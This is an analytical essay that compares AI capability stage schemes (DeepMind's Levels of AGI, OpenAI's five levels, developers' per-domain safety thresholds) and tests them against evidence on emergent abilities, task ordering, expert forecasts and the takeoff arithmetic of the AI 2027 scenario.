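### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hoped *Levels of AGI* would give people a common language for discussing progress towards it, as the driving levels had done for cars. Their scheme combines performance, shown in the table, with generality, which is either narrow or general. For example, they rated the chess computer Deep Blue as level 4 narrow and the ChatGPT of September 2023 as level 1 general, or "Emerging AGI". A later revision, *Position*,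 renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

A general system's level is the one it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so its overall rating was Emerging. Similarly, a system at level 4 on one task and level 1 on all others is an Exceptional narrow AI for that task but only an Emerging AGI.

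The rating of a less extreme system depends on what "most" means. Suppose a system takes ten tests and its results, as percentiles of skilled adults, are 99.5, 99, 98, 96, 94, 91, 80, 60, 40 and 20.

| Share of tasks required | Percentile reached on that share | Overall level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 91 | Expert |
| 80% | 60 | Competent |
| 90% | 40 | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues decline to set the percentage of tasks a system must perform at a given level, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also leave open which tasks count and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. Until someone settles these questions, two people could apply the scheme correctly and give the same system different levels. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish each model's mixture of levels across tasks, which would avoid the problem.

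It is also unclear who should decide which level a system has reached. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels and notes that certification remains linked to the laboratory that wrote them. The original ratings were informal. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but the Expert level requires a comparison with adults skilled at drawing rather than with most people.

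The levels are ordinal, and the steps between them are probably unequal. If skill follows a bell curve, the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile is 1.3 standard deviations and the step from the 90th to the 99th is 1.0. The best of a million skilled adults would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the 99th percentile, so the step from Exceptional to Superhuman could be more than twice as large as the one before it.

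Generality has only two values, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) consider this too few in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five grades based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

The DeepMind scheme has a separate scale for autonomy, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. This scale resembles the driving levels more closely than the performance levels do, because it describes how people and AI share the work. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people can use even a very capable system as a simple tool.

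Google DeepMind has since proposed a stricter way to treat uneven systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) compares a system with people on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system that falls below the human median on any of them has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the levels from Competent upwards use adults who already have the relevant skill.

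### OpenAI's five levels

Bloomberg made OpenAI's levels public in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reproduces the definitions of the five levels: chatbots can use conversational language, reasoners can solve problems at a human level, agents can take actions, innovators can aid in invention, and organizations can do the work of an organization. Quartz adds that reasoners can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools, and that agents can act for a user for several days.

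These criteria are hard to apply. Experts do far better on GPQA Diamond within their own field than outside it, so "doctorate-level" could refer to either level of performance. It is also unclear how much help counts as aiding in invention. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI belongs on the scale. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and none of the five levels matches that definition. Level 5 seems to demand more, because it requires doing the work of a whole organisation, which no single person can do.

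OpenAI judges its own progress. According to PYMNTS, it told staff in July 2024 that it was at level 1 and approaching level 2. ForkLog reports that OpenAI might adjust the levels after feedback.

The reported definitions of OpenAI's levels include no rule for classifying a system that meets the criterion for a higher level but not a lower one. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, arguably meets the criterion for level 4 because it helps scientists make discoveries, but it does not meet the one for level 1 because it cannot hold a conversation. Such gaps are possible because each level tests a different kind of ability, and a system that can aid in invention may not be able to work alone for several days. DeepMind's performance levels instead set a rising standard on the same tasks, so a system that reaches the 99th percentile on a task has necessarily reached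 the 50th.

### Safety thresholds for each domain

Developers set safety thresholds for each domain instead of giving a model one overall rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, separately assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches a dangerous level in one domain needs stronger safeguards there even if it is weak in the others. Under DeepMind's "most tasks" rule, by contrast, a model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre rating.

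#### GPT-6 Astra and cybersecurity

In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

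On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during these tests. In tests led by experts, it escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

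This is strong evidence of dangerous skill, but OpenAI still had to judge how far the results would carry over to other targets. The first condition mentions "many" systems, while the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system.

#### Claude Opus 5.5, weapons and the speed of research

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, assesses the model's capabilities in chemical and biological weapons separately from those in AI research. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making novel ones. Opus 5.5 shares several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

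Anthropic found that the model was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers in AI research. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR tested the model before release, and Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own, but METR says it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

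METR published a fuller investigation of Anthropic on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so it holds only if every point on that index represents the same amount of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

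On a simple reading, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the interval and 2.4 at the upper end, so the data don't show whether AI has doubled the pace. But METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had probably been crossed, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi).

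Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

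### Real breaks and convenient cuts

A new stage could mark an abrupt change in a system's abilities or an arbitrary point on a quantity that changes smoothly. The research speed threshold of 2 is an arbitrary point. Successive estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic were at least 1.5, about 1.7 and about 1.9, and there is no known reason to expect anything special at 2.

A line can still be useful. The risk of a crash rises gradually with a driver's blood alcohol level, but the police need a legal limit. It is a mistake, though, to treat the date a model crosses the line as the date of a sudden change. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.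 The official stage changed in those weeks largely because OpenAI knew more about the model.

Developers can also change their thresholds, and the dates when models crossed a threshold can be used to track progress only if it stayed the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both the automation of AI research and the development of novel weapons.

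### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The best-known evidence for real breaks comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance as models grew, then rose sharply past a certain size. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

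Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Under exact-match scoring, a model that gets four of five digits right in a multiplication problem scores zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

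The effect is easy to reproduce. If a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then:

P(success) = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 50 | Success on 10-step tasks | Success on 50-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 90% | 61% |

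When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99 on a 50-step task, the average number of correct steps increases by only a tenth, from 45 to 49.5, but success on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 61%. On the 10-step tasks, success starts to improve much earlier and the improvement looks more gradual. The same progress can therefore seem sudden or steady depending on how long the benchmark's tasks are.

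Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing every one of 100 tasks, and would then seem to lack the ability completely. Schaeffer and colleagues found that with larger test sets, small models did better than chance on arithmetic even when only exact answers counted.

A jump in results can matter in practice even if the underlying ability develops smoothly. A browser attack that must exploit several flaws in sequence fails if any step fails, so completing only some of the steps is worth little to the attacker. Smooth improvement in the separate steps could take models from almost never completing such an attack to usually completing it within a generation or two.

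The formula is also too simple for many real tasks, because it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. If a model with 90% accuracy per step notices and corrects four out of five of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises to 98%, and it completes 36% of 50-step tasks instead of 0.5%. Getting better at checking its work could therefore cause a large jump in the model's completion rate even if its first attempts did not improve.

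Later research suggests that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with metrics that gave partial credit. Gradual improvement in predicting text seems to have produced a fairly abrupt change in what the models could do.

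Such a change may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task at which they had performed no better than chance. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and how much weaker depended on the amount of training data. They used this pattern to estimate when the ability would appear without extra training, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the largest they had used.

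## Whether abilities arrive in the order that stages assume

A level scheme with a fixed order implies that any system that passes a later stage has already passed every earlier one, and researchers can check whether this is true. School arithmetic roughly follows such an order. A pupil who can do long division can almost certainly subtract, so a teacher who knows the hardest thing a pupil can do can guess most of what else the pupil can do.

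This is a claim about the abilities of each system. It differs from the historical claim that some AI system managed one task before any system managed another. First successes always come in some order, so a historical sequence is informative only if somebody predicted it.

### Guttman scales

The sociologist Louis Guttman developed a way to test such sequences in the 1940s, for answers to survey questions. Applied to AI, it starts from a table with the tasks in the order the scheme claims, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. On a perfect Guttman scale, every system has an unbroken run of passes followed by failures, so the number of passes shows exactly which tasks it passed. Here are four invented systems:

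| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| System C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| System D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

D has three passes, so it should have passed tasks 1 to 3. It failed task 3 and passed task 4 instead, which makes two errors. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of results that the scale gets right:

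1 − errors/responses = 1 − 2/16 = 0.875

This is just below the customary minimum of 0.90. But researchers count errors in different ways (Linacre, 2000, *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*). A more lenient rule counts the fewest results that would have to change to make the table perfect. Changing D's failure on task 3 to a pass would be enough, so D has only one error under this rule and the coefficient rises to 0.94.

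Putting task 4 before task 3 wouldn't help, because C would then have the two errors instead of D. C and D form an order reversal, so no sequence fits both. If C had passed all four tasks, however, the scheme's original order would still be wrong, but the new sequence would fit every system.

The coefficient can also be high when the sequence adds little. In this table, guessing the most common result for each task gets 13 of the 16 results right, or 0.81, without any information about which systems are strong. The sequence gets only one more right. The coefficient of scalability divides this gain by the largest possible gain. Here the sequence gains one result out of a possible three, so the coefficient is 0.33. Researchers usually want at least 0.60. In *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, from California State University, Northridge, ten people answer five questions. The reproducibility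 is 0.90, but guessing the most common answers gives only 0.60, so the scalability is 0.75.

In Linacre's simulations, reproducibility also depended on how widely the test-takers differed in ability. A sample that ran from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra would show high reproducibility almost automatically, because the oldest model would fail nearly everything and the newest would pass nearly everything. Systems of similar overall strength provide a harder test of the sequence.

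### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and Waymo's software drives cars. Each system can do its own task but none of the other three. In any order of the four tasks, one system fits the sequence and the other three have two errors each. The coefficient of reproducibility is therefore 1 − 6/16, or 0.625. Predicting that every system fails every task would be more accurate, at 0.75.

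These systems are counterexamples to any sequence that is supposed to hold for all AI, but not to a scheme that covers only general systems or, like Google DeepMind's, rates general and narrow systems separately.

Leaving out narrow systems is reasonable, but it limits what a scheme can predict. Self-driving software, for example, can replace drivers whatever stage general AI has reached. Whoever proposes a scheme also has to define "general" before seeing the results. Otherwise they could dismiss any system that broke the sequence as not general enough, and the claimed order would hold by definition.

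Language models are general by most definitions, yet they seem to gain abilities in a different order than many people would expect. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, take recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems in mathematics as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. But in *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, 44.4% of the tasks that should take a person less than half an hour were hard for AI agents.

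A scheme that puts routine computer work before research mathematics therefore looks doubtful. But the two results come from different systems, so they don't show a reversal within one system. They also go out of date quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within months of its release, and newer agents may do much better on office tasks.

### Moravec's paradox

People who design stages often rank tasks by how hard they are for humans, so work requiring years of study comes after work almost anyone can do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed nearly the opposite order in computers, which could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests and draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which had spent a billion years improving perception and movement, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought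 reasoning seems especially difficult only because people haven't yet mastered it.

*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes this from the modern slogan that tasks hard for humans are easy for computers, and vice versa. Epoch AI also defends only a narrower version, that a skill should be hard for AI if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but until cultural evolution sped up, being good at it gave little advantage among others who were bad at it, so fluent chatbots don't contradict this version.

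*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, argues that nobody had tested the paradox and that it reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Across all 400, difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for AI. If researchers discuss every task in the last two groups but only 20 in each of the first two, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.67.

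The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning greatly improved object recognition. Its own claims about what AI can't do may also become outdated. It says AI can't yet reason well enough to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, including scientific research. Later results in mathematics cast some doubt on that, although a proof is easier to check than a legal argument or a medical theory.

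#### Difficulty for people and for AI

Several studies from 2026 compare the two kinds of difficulty, and most find that they rise together. In *OSWorld 2.0*, contrary to the slogan, the share of tasks that agents found hard rose from 44.4% for the shortest tasks to 57.4% for tasks of up to two hours and 76.3% for longer ones. But only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for agents, so how easy a task is for humans was still a poor guide to how agents would do.

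*The Shared Word* (2026) gave models 200 Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B solved 46.8% of the puzzles where all three judgments were correct and 17.8% of those where none were. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles where no human judgment was correct.

*CogToM* (2026) tests whether models understand other people's minds. On most types of question, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. But on perception questions, the models scored below 30%, even though the experts always agreed.

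A study by Wang and colleagues helps to reconcile the two sides. They gave small puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty by how long people took to reach a correct answer and how much reasoning text the models produced. Within each type, puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. But across all 100 main puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

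Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Time for people | Reasoning by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | 10 seconds | 800 tokens |
| Harder maze | 20 seconds | 1,000 tokens |
| Easier arithmetic puzzle | 60 seconds | 100 tokens |
| Harder arithmetic puzzle | 90 seconds | 200 tokens |

The harder maze and the harder arithmetic puzzle are harder for both people and the AI. But arithmetic is harder than mazes for people, and the reverse is true for the AI. In the real data, arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, and mazes were the hardest for the models. Results were mostly similar across the three models, with correlations between them of 0.76 to 0.88 across all the puzzles.

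The puzzles are simple, and time and reasoning length are only rough measures of difficulty. If the pattern holds more widely, though, how hard people find tasks is a reasonable guide to the order of stages that require increasingly good performance on one kind of task, as DeepMind's performance levels do. It is a poor guide when each stage tests a different kind of ability, as in OpenAI's scheme.

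### What experts expected

Surveys of AI researchers directly test whether anyone can predict the order in which AI gains abilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones and received 352 responses. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander judged which of these milestones AI had reached. The table shows the median forecasts for six of them alongside his judgments as of June 2023.

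| Milestone | Expected wait from 2016 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds, a video game | 3.0 years | Not by June 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.6 years | Not by June 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 years | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 years | 2023 |
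| Answer factual questions with no definite answer | 10.0 years | 2022 |

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry before AI could write simple programs or history essays. The opposite had already happened by June 2023, so later progress can't change the order.

Alexander's full list marks 11 milestones as reached and 21 as not reached, which gives 231 pairs in which the order is known. The researchers had expected both milestones in the same year in 57 of these pairs. Of the other 174, they had the order right in 115 and wrong in 59, or about a third, whereas random guesses would be wrong about half the time. The share they had wrong falls to 27% if two milestones with an unclear status, speech transcription and building a 3D scene from video, count as not reached.

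Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, also found some skill in the forecasts. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The real forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.31 when he randomly reassigned them to different milestones, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. However, he shuffled them only once, and another shuffle could give a different score. He later changed his verdict on two milestones, and the corrected score for the real forecasts is 0.21. AI had advanced faster than forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

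A repeat of the survey in 2022 predicted the order less accurately. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. One reason is that the median forecast was 2027 for half of the 32 tasks, which left those tasks unranked. He suspects that the researchers chose a waiting time based on how hard a task sounded: about three years if easy, five to ten if moderately hard and about fifty if very hard.

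The expected order had also changed. In 2016 the researchers expected a robot to beat the fastest runners over five kilometres in 2026, a quarter of a century before AI would match the top students in the Putnam mathematics competition. By 2022 they expected the Putnam result in 2027 and the robot's win in 2032. In the next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 21 of the 32 forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later.

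In 2016, they had expected research mathematics to come last, with a median estimate of 43.4 years. This milestone requires AI to choose and prove publishable theorems routinely and without help, so solving some open problems may not meet it. But AI has made substantial progress towards it more than 30 years before the median date.

### Orders that survive the counterexamples

Similar systems with similar training seem to acquire abilities in similar orders. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on 91 simple tasks at about 20 points during pretraining. They recorded when each model first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late.

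Liu and colleagues found the agreement only with fixed accuracy thresholds, not with thresholds set at a fixed fraction of each model's own best score. They also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which may raise the correlation if the models failed to learn the same tasks.

Models also seem to lose abilities in a common order. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) compares how much performance on each task fell when models were damaged by compression and other changes. The median correlation between models was 0.946. It dropped to 0.678 after accounting for how securely the undamaged models could do each task, which suggests that much of the shared order reflects how fragile each ability already was.

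These regularities may not last through later training. Cheng and colleagues found that training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen better at planning and Gemma worse. The order in which abilities appear during pretraining is therefore weak evidence about the order in which finished products will reach a scheme's stages.

Some orders follow from the tasks themselves. Liu and colleagues built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. Models usually learned the parts before the combination, as we would expect when the combined answer is right only if every step is right. A scheme could use a partial order, which ranks only tasks linked in this way and leaves others, such as proving theorems and doing laundry, unranked relative to each other. None of the cases above refutes such a scheme.

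A partial order makes fewer predictions, but they can still be useful. If a cyberattack has five necessary steps, testing a system on each step can give a regulator some warning before the system can carry out the whole attack. But the steps have to be necessary for the task, not just steps that people go through when they learn it. Children learn to recognise and move chess pieces before they play well, but Deep Blue played well even though it needed people to move its pieces.

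Revising the whole sequence to match past results is riskier. Ten tasks can be arranged in more than 3.6 million sequences, so with only a few systems, one sequence may match their results well by luck. A revised sequence needs testing on systems whose results were unknown when the sequence was chosen.

The 2016 survey also asked when AI could replace people in whole occupations. Grace and colleagues report regional medians of 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 31 to 46 for surgeons and 80 to 124 for AI researchers. A system does not need to be able to drive a truck or operate on a patient before it can do AI research, so a partial order would leave these jobs unranked. Staged takeoff scenarios reverse the surveyed researchers' order by putting the automation of AI research before that of most other work.

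## How staged takeoff scenarios link one milestone to the next, and how they have fared

Staged takeoff scenarios put AI research early in the sequence because an AI system that can do it speeds up the development of better AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that automates its own research during 2027 and has AI far beyond human ability by December. When they wrote it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

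The economists object that the milestones may be in the wrong order. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research requires so many different abilities that AI might take it over after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reply in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement with the scenario's calculations, that AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own research, that they can easily get data on it, and that it depends on cognitive skills.

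### The four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 years | 250 |
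| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | – | 2,000 |

The first three milestones also require the AI to work 30 times as fast as a person, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has researchers.

Part of this order holds by definition. Coding is a component of AI research, so any superhuman researcher must also be a superhuman coder. But the two can arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.

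The third milestone requires the AI to be twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher, so how good the AI must be depends on the scale used. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance in ratios, so the AI's work must be worth 4 × 4, or 16, times the best researcher's. On a scale of plain differences, if the median researcher is at 1 unit and the best is at 4, the gap is 3 units. The AI must then be 6 units above the best researcher, at 10, which makes its work worth only 2.5 times as much. They prefer ratios because these better describe the spread of ability among researchers, but nobody has shown that equal ratios are equal gains in research ability.

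### From years of human work to months

For each gap, the forecast starts with the time a fixed group of human researchers with a fixed supply of computers would need to cross it without AI. It then divides this by the research speed-up, the number of weeks of unaided progress that the company makes in one week with AI. A speed-up of 25 would turn the 19 years between the superhuman and superintelligent researcher into about nine months.

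But the speed-up is also rising, from 25 at the start of the gap to 250 at the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially between the two. If each equal share of the work multiplies the speed-up by the same factor, the time T for a gap that would take humans H years, with a speed-up of a at the start and b at the end, is:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For this gap, the calculation gives 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.30, or 0.30 years, which matches the published median. The first half of the work takes 2.7 months and the second half takes less than one month, because the speed-up has reached a factor of 79 by the midpoint.

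The same formula gives 0.16 years for the last gap, which again matches the published figure, and 0.40 years for the first. The published figure for the first gap is 0.3 because that median includes a 15% chance that there is no gap. Across the three gaps, 118 years of human research would take about ten months, compared with a median of about a year in the full simulation.

The result depends heavily on the human-only times, which are largely guesses. The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that about 10 years' worth of research will have gone into an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and that 5 more years would make it a superhuman researcher, multiplying the total by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so they multiply the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 33.75, which adds about 19 years. If the earlier step took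 10 years instead of 5, the total would double twice, from 20 years to 80, and the gap would take 60 human years. By the formula above, the AI would then need about 11 months to cross it instead of under four.

The published ranges are correspondingly wide. The 80% interval for the human-only time is 2.3 to 380 years for this gap and 2.4 years to a million years for the last. The forecast range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The project consulted three professional forecasters, who thought an AI company would need about a year, rather than 0.3 years, to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher.

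The speed-up estimates are no better supported. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which cheap, fast coding could help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, and multiplied their guesses for each. This gave a speed-up of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 times for the superhuman researcher, which they thought too high, so they adopted 25, the approximate result of two methods based on small surveys. One survey question asked how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best. Eight people answered it, all friends of theirs. Using the method for one milestone and rejecting it for the other isn't necessarily wrong, but it shows how much the chain depends on judgment. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer saying so.

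### How the slowest task limits the total

Suppose AI speeds up 90% of research work tenfold and leaves the rest untouched. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 19, with 9 for the accelerated part and 10 for the rest, so research is about 5.3 times as fast. Averaging the speed-ups (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) gives 9.1, which is too high because the untouched work now takes up more than half of the time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

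This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run on several processors. It sets a demanding condition for each of the milestones:

| Total speed-up | Largest share of the original work that AI can leave untouched |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 250 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% |

With a 2,000-fold speed-up, a project that used to take a year could contain no more than about four hours of work that AI doesn't accelerate, including time spent waiting for experiments. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls a speed-up of this size colossal and says it would help if the scenario described the specific activities that make up AI research, since those activities determine which abilities AI would need.

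Training new models is one likely source of delay. The last gap between milestones in *AI 2027* lasts 0.16 years, or about two months, so a single two-month training run would fill it. The original forecast left out retraining. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, added retraining to its model in August 2026 and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely.

#### When substitution weakens the limit

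Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. If AI labour becomes cheap enough, they might instead use more of it to avoid the slow tasks. For example, they could use the extra labour to design smaller experiments that finish sooner.

Suppose they can halve the 10 days of waiting by adding 20 days' worth of work that AI accelerates. At a tenfold speed-up, the project takes 5 + 110/10, or 16 days, instead of 19. At a hundredfold speed-up, it takes about 6 days instead of 11. Substitution therefore saves more time as AI gets faster, but only while there are slow tasks it can replace. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for any shortage of the scarce one, but if it is below 1, the scarce input still limits output.

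Kokotajlo and Lifland instead argue that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and went no faster than before, because each experiment would teach researchers more. They call this skill research taste and think it could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, because they see no sign of human researchers approaching a limit. The eight respondents thought that better taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers. This supports the idea that taste matters, but a difference within the human range is weak evidence of how far the returns continue above it.

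Reports from inside Anthropic are consistent with a limit on the overall speedup. In informal polls in October 2026, staff with access to its best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR's estimates imply that AI had sped up the company overall by only about 1.7 times. Under Amdahl's law, both figures could be true if AI accelerated only 45% of the research process. The simpler explanation is that the staff overestimated their gains, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

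### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

Even a large speed-up does not necessarily lead to runaway growth, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far makes the AI four times as productive. Going from 10 units of research to 20 takes 10 units of work, and going from 20 to 40 takes 20. The second step requires twice as much work, but the AI works four times as fast, so the step takes half as long. If each doubling only doubled the AI's productivity, every step would take equally long. If productivity rose by less than that, each step would take longer than the last.

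Researchers call the number of doublings in productivity that come from one doubling of the total r, so r is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Runaway growth from software alone requires r to stay above 1. The numbers in *AI 2027* imply an r of 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model of takeoff is a forerunner, used 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 once the need for computers and data is counted, and that it would soon fall below 1 if it started higher. Much of the disagreement is about measurement. Davidson mostly looked at how much less computing power newer methods need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to abilities that older methods might not have reached with any amount of computing power, which are much harder to put on a scale.

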